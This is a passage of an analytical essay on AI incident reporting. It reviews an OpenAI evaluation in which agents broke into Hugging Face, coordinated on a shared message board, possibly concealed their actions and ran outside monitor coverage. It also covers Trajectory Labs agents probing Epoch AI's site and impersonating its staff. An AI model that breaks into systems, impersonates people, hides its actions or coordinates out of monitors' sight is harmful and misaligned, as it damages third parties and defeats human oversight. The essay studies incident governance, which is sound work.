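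The missing reasons also make it hard to judge the remedies. OpenAI now requires its monitors to run whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in, uses tools in an evaluation. After the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Pausing by default should protect the next person on call. But if the staff on 27 June thought hacking was normal in a hacking test, they might have classed the alert as a false positive and let the run continue under the new rule too.

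### What METR was free to ask

METR's investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, partly to fill data gaps they had pointed out, and they worked there for six days in total. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

They could not choose their subject freely. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions:

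- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what the agents did, in order
- how the agents reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they collaborated
- whether the test itself contributed, a question that OpenAI asked METR to add

Everything else was out of scope, including how well the safeguards worked, how OpenAI investigated and what it planned to fix. OpenAI set the dates as 26 June to 13 July, which include the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July. But none of the seven questions is about a decision by OpenAI's staff.

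OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This worry affected some of its drafting choices, though it stands by its conclusions. A government accident investigator would have less reason to worry about this because they don't depend on an invitation.

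There was so much material that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that these agents made errors and often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so METR's account of the deception may be too charitable. Human investigators who assume local rationality can also slip from understanding a person's view into agreeing with it.

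### An explanation from the published record

In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) uses what OpenAI and METR published to try to explain the human side of the incident. He objects to the popular description of the agents as "going rogue" because it treats their autonomy as the cause and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions. In his reading, each group saw a different problem, which suggested a different response. A researcher with a transcript could see a model behaving oddly, the security team could see suspicious use of credentials, the people running the shared service could see a fault, and Hugging Face saw an intruder. Nobody with the authority to stop the evaluation put these views together.

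Singh also warns that people can come to see repairing a service as enough reason to restart. He compares this to the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which found that people at NASA had repeatedly judged technical problems to be manageable until they accepted them as normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

Singh's account of separate views fits the restart of 7 July better than the comparison with Challenger does. People can only get used to a problem they know about, and the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board. Normalization might explain the advice of 27 June if the on-call staff had often seen agents misbehave in tests, but someone would have to ask them whether they had.

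Singh wants OpenAI's safety team to assess the findings of both research and security staff before work resumes, and to have the power to refuse a restart. The company would have to record its evidence and reasons each time. This record would help the next investigator as much as the safety team, because it would preserve what people believed before they knew the outcome. He adds that outside evaluators need time to check the evidence, permission to examine the company's decisions, and access that continues even if their conclusions are unwelcome.

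### A smaller incident with two accounts

In October 2026, agents in a test by the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* covers three such events, in which the agents accessed no private data. Epoch AI and Trajectory published their accounts on the same day in November. According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), Trajectory had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. Neely also reports that Trajectory describes its failures in detail, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave.

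OpenAI's report has no such detail about staffing. Even so, the medical leave could become a first story about an absent manager. A second story would also explain why the tests depended on one person and why nobody took over.

Epoch AI proposed that firms testing AI agents should, at a minimum, obtain informed consent beforehand, actively monitor the test and report fully afterwards. No regulator had required either organisation to publish its account. Neely thinks each organisation was open because it knew the other would publish, though he concedes that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

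The Hugging Face case suggests a limit to that pressure. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew of its own part in it, which left OpenAI little chance of keeping the incident quiet. But Hugging Face could only describe what had happened in its own systems. It could not have known that two weeks earlier somebody at OpenAI had advised against stopping the test. Only OpenAI, or an investigator with the power to question its staff, can explain why that advice was given.

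## What AI incident databases record

People build incident databases so that organisations can find and learn from the results of each other's investigations. Two of the main ones for AI are the AI Incident Database and the AI Incidents Monitor. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the Monitor. Both databases depend on news reports, which limits what they can record about causes.

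### The AI Incident Database

Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail* explains that Sean McGregor modelled the database on aviation databases and on computer security's Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Aviation databases include events less serious than disasters. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns someone. The CVE list gives each known software flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it in the same way. McGregor wanted developers to use AI incidents similarly. For example, a product manager planning a recommender for children could look up incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate content, and write requirements to prevent a repeat.

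Anyone can submit an article to the AI Incident Database through a web form. An editor then decides whether it describes "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and involves an AI system. A plausible argument that harm occurred is enough. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an example of a near harm. If the event is new, the editor gives it a number. Otherwise, the editor adds the article to the existing incident.

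*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) lists six key fields for each incident: its date, a description, the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the parties allegedly harmed, and the attached reports. In incident 1695, an AI scribe transcribing a medical appointment added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to an Australian patient's record. The six fields cover what happened, to whom, and whose product it was, but have no place for why the clinic chose the scribe or whether anyone checked its notes. A reader can learn those details only from the attached article, if the journalist included them.

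The date field also causes trouble, because a single date suits a car crash better than a problem that builds up slowly inside an organisation. Paeth and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm went on for years as children went into foster care.

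The AI Incident Database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025. By September 2026, its home page showed incidents numbered as high as 1697. This growth is a poor guide to how fast AI harm is growing, because new entries can cover old events. Incident 1690, added in September 2026, is based on a 2022 news story about a Kansas police lieutenant who tracked his estranged wife with a licence-plate reader.

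The editors have also tried to get accounts from companies. *Introducing AI Incident Responses* (Schwartz, 2022) announced a form on which organisations involved in an incident could give their own analysis, as companies do after cyberattacks. The database would publicly credit those that did. By March 2025 the editors had tagged 163 reports as responses. Richards and colleagues found that only five were official, proactive statements from a developer or deployer, and none of the 163 seemed to have come directly from a company. In those five, the companies said they intended to learn but did not explain what they had learned. This is what one would expect if McGregor's argument about lawsuits is right.

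### The OECD's monitor and reporting framework

The OECD's monitor automatically picks out AI incidents in real time from reputable news outlets, which the OECD selects by web traffic. An entry contains a summary, the type and severity of harm, the people affected, the industry, the country and an explanation of why the event counts as an AI incident. Automation lets the OECD cover more news than volunteers could, but the entries still contain only what journalists found out.

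The OECD also wants governments to collect reports that they can compare across borders. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, gathered 88 possible criteria from the monitor, the AI Incident Database, an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems and an OECD portal on product recalls. They kept 10 that appeared in at least three of these sources and added 19 that they considered essential. Seven of the resulting 29 are mandatory:

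- a title
- a description
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

Only the third question is about causes. Reporters can tick one or more options, including "direct cause", "contributing factor", "overreliance and intentional misuse" and "human error". "Human error" covers developers, operators and users, and one of the OECD's examples is an operator who misinterprets the AI's recommendations. A reporter can therefore fully answer this mandatory question with a first story. A reporter who thinks that a confusing display misled the operator can explain this only in the accompanying text.

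The method of selection helps explain this gap. None of the four sources is a scheme for investigating accidents, so organisational causes were unlikely to appear in three of them. Perset and colleagues acknowledge that authorities may need further guidelines to collect information about causes from people with privileged access.

### Two taxonomies

Researchers have also classified some of the AI Incident Database's entries in more detail, using taxonomies that other organisations contribute. One of these, CSET's AI Harm Framework, counts an event as AI harm only if the harm can be linked directly to the behaviour of an AI system, according to the database's *CSETv1 Charts*. The framework distinguishes tangible harm, which involves observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which includes bias against a protected group. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that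 may yet occur. Two annotators classify each incident independently, and colleagues review their work.

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) covers the technical causes of incidents. An expert annotator records what the system was for (such as face recognition), which technology it used, and what went wrong technically (such as training data that represented some groups badly). News articles rarely settle these questions, so the annotator labels each answer "known" if the reports establish it or "potential" if the annotator inferred it.

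In September 2024, when the database had just over 750 incidents, annotators had applied CSET's taxonomy to 214 of them and GMF to 188. The database has since roughly doubled in size. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that no taxonomy on the database's own site covers every incident. The MIT AI Risk Repository uses a language model to classify every incident by risk and severity and to list possible causes. But the model works from the same reports, so its output on anything the journalists left out is a guess.

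### Sorting the fields

The table sorts the fields of four schemes by what they describe. "Other" covers descriptions, dates, places, sources and what people did afterwards.

| Scheme | Harm | System and its use | Technical cause | Organisational condition | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, key incident fields | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| CSET's harm taxonomy, charted fields | 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
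| OECD framework | 6 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 29 |
| CSET's components for mandatory reports | 18 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 31 |

Some fields could go in more than one column. The table lists the OECD's question about the system's role as a technical cause, although some of the answer options concern people. The second row covers only the 12 of 70 fields in CSET's taxonomy that the database charts, so it understates how much the taxonomy covers harm. The OECD's summary of all 70 fields mentions systems, sectors, entities, locations, dates and harms, but no organisational causes.

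The last row comes from *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), which proposes a list of what companies should have to report. The list has two organisational elements, "existing safeguards and policies" and "other factors", which covers weak governance and missing safeguards as well as misuse by users. Besides 12 AI databases and documents, Dixon and Frase studied seven reporting systems from transport, health care and cybersecurity, which may be why their list has any organisational elements.

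The emphasis on harm is reasonable for a regulator deciding which cases are urgent, but an engineer trying to prevent the next incident needs to know more about the conditions that led to past ones.

### Entering the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test because many of its details are public. The AI Incident Database's six fields would hold the date, OpenAI as developer and deployer, and Hugging Face as the harmed party. The next table shows where seven other known facts would go in the two longer schemes.

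| Known fact | OECD framework | CSET's components |
|---|---|---|
| The agents used a shared message board | Interaction of multiple AI systems | Technical factors |
| Training had rewarded a related kind of cheating | The AI model | Technical factors |
| OpenAI's monitors did not cover these evaluations | "Human error", which includes inadequate monitoring | Existing safeguards and policies |
| A team saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May | Free text | Free text |
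| On-call staff advised on 27 June that nobody needed to stop the run | Free text | Free text |
| Leaders of the response on 4 July did not know about the message board | Free text | Free text |
| OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July | Free text | Free text |

The technical facts fit well. The third fact, OpenAI's choice of where to run its monitors, fits the OECD framework only as somebody's error, although it was a condition that OpenAI's staff worked under. For the last four, a reporter could tick "human error" on the OECD's form or "weak governance" on one based on CSET's list, but neither label would record what people saw or decided.

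An editor at the AI Incident Database could preserve these facts by attaching OpenAI's technical report, where readers could find them. But a safety engineer could not search the database for other cases in which staff saw a warning and carried on, which makes it hard to learn whether the advice of 27 June was unusual or a common response to odd behaviour in tests.

### What news-based records can support

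News reports are good enough for sorting harms into broad kinds. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* uses more than 200 incidents from the database to identify six ways AI causes harm, some intentional, such as misuse, and some unintentional. Trends are harder to infer from news reports. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. That could reflect a real change in the incidents themselves, or journalists may be more interested in deepfakes than in faulty benefits systems.

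Richards and colleagues accept the criticism that these records teach developers little about technical failure, and use the records to study responsibility instead. They first coded all 962 incidents by who suffered harm and whether the reports identified the developer and deployer. They then read the 638 reports on the 48 incidents with tagged responses, and finally compared groups of similar incidents to see which led to a response.

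They found that knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with responses. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4 percent of the database and 29 percent of incidents with responses. In one of these deepfake incidents, someone circulated fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey high school. The reports cover what the parents, school, police and lawmakers did over the following months, up to the state's promise of new laws.

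The statistical evidence for this is weak. With 48 incidents, the gap between 45 and 33 percent amounts to about six cases, which could be chance. The editors had also begun to tag reactions from victims and politicians as responses, so the deepfake figure partly measures public anger rather than company accountability. Richards and colleagues also suggest that organisations get better responses than users do. Microsoft wrote a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but opened an official inquiry when it harmed another organisation. The researchers call this evidence tentative. Their method is more convincing for single cases like the school, where many articles follow the same people over time.

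Public sources usually reveal little about the causes of an incident, but the crash in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian is an exception. In a 2022 study of the crash, Carl Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. He could do this because public investigators had examined the crash and published their findings. Most incidents in the database have had no such investigation.

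### Proposals for richer records

Two recent proposals would collect more about causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent: its training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools.
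- Contextual factors come from the particular use: the task, the available tools and the information the agent received.
- Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

In the imagined case of the agent that deletes customer records, the cognitive error might be a misreading of "tidy the server". The contextual factor would be permission to delete, which Ezell and colleagues would class as excessive tool access. Training that rewarded finishing a task without asking would be a system factor. To check each of these, an investigator would need the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and details of its tools. The scheme therefore covers both what was in the model's input and what its training had rewarded. Because it also treats the agent's error as a product of the other factors, an investigator would find it harder to stop at "the model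 misbehaved".

Ezell and colleagues drew partly on aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts causes into four levels, from lowest to highest: unsafe acts (such as errors of skill), preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. The three groups for AI agents correspond roughly to the lower two levels. An investigator could record that the agent had too much access, but no group is meant for the manager who approved that access or the deadline the manager was trying to meet.

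The template by Sidhu and colleagues requires reporters to describe the suspected contributing factors in their own words, including organisational ones, and then tick all that apply from a list. The list includes "organisational context" and "governance or policy gaps". After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could have ticked both and described the advice of 27 June in the text. But the template has no specific question about earlier warnings or how staff understood them, so OpenAI could also have written just one vague sentence.

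The proposed form's follow-up reports may be more valuable than its boxes. Companies would submit initial, later and final reports under the same incident number, and would mark dates and figures as known, estimated or unknown. OpenAI published its technical report more than six weeks after the break-in. Companies that have to complete a form within days will leave out most of a second story unless they can add to it later.

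HFACS is also an imperfect model, because an investigator can tick "unsafe supervision", just like "human error", without finding out why the decision seemed sensible to the supervisor.

### Narratives and fixed fields

A sceptic could say that no set of fields can hold a second story, because a second story depends on how events connect. For example, the restart of 7 July is easier to understand alongside what the leaders of the response did not know, and recording the two in separate fields loses that connection.

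Fields can also prompt people to write a better narrative, although the objection is right about storage. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with little guidance may produce uninformative answers. They quote a question from the European Commission's template, "What is the likely cause?", which prompts people to name only one cause. A more useful prompt would be "Who noticed an earlier sign of this problem, and what did they think it meant?" The answer would still be free text, but it would be incomplete if a company left out the sighting in late May.

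Fields can also lead readers to a longer account. One could record whether anyone has investigated the incident, and another could link to the findings. If the Uber entry had linked to Macrae's 24 sources of risk, an engineer could have found them from a short record. Frase and Dixon's *AI Incident Collection* likewise calls for collecting both structured and unstructured data.

Dixon and Frase argue that simple, practical forms encourage people to report, and the OECD made 22 of its 29 criteria optional to keep reporting manageable. The extra questions about warnings and decisions would therefore fit better in the follow-up report, when the company has had time to interview its staff.

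Editors of databases that rely on news reports would often have to leave these fields blank. They could use GMF's labels and mark an organisational cause as known, potential or unknown. Regulators could then count the unexplained incidents and choose some to investigate.
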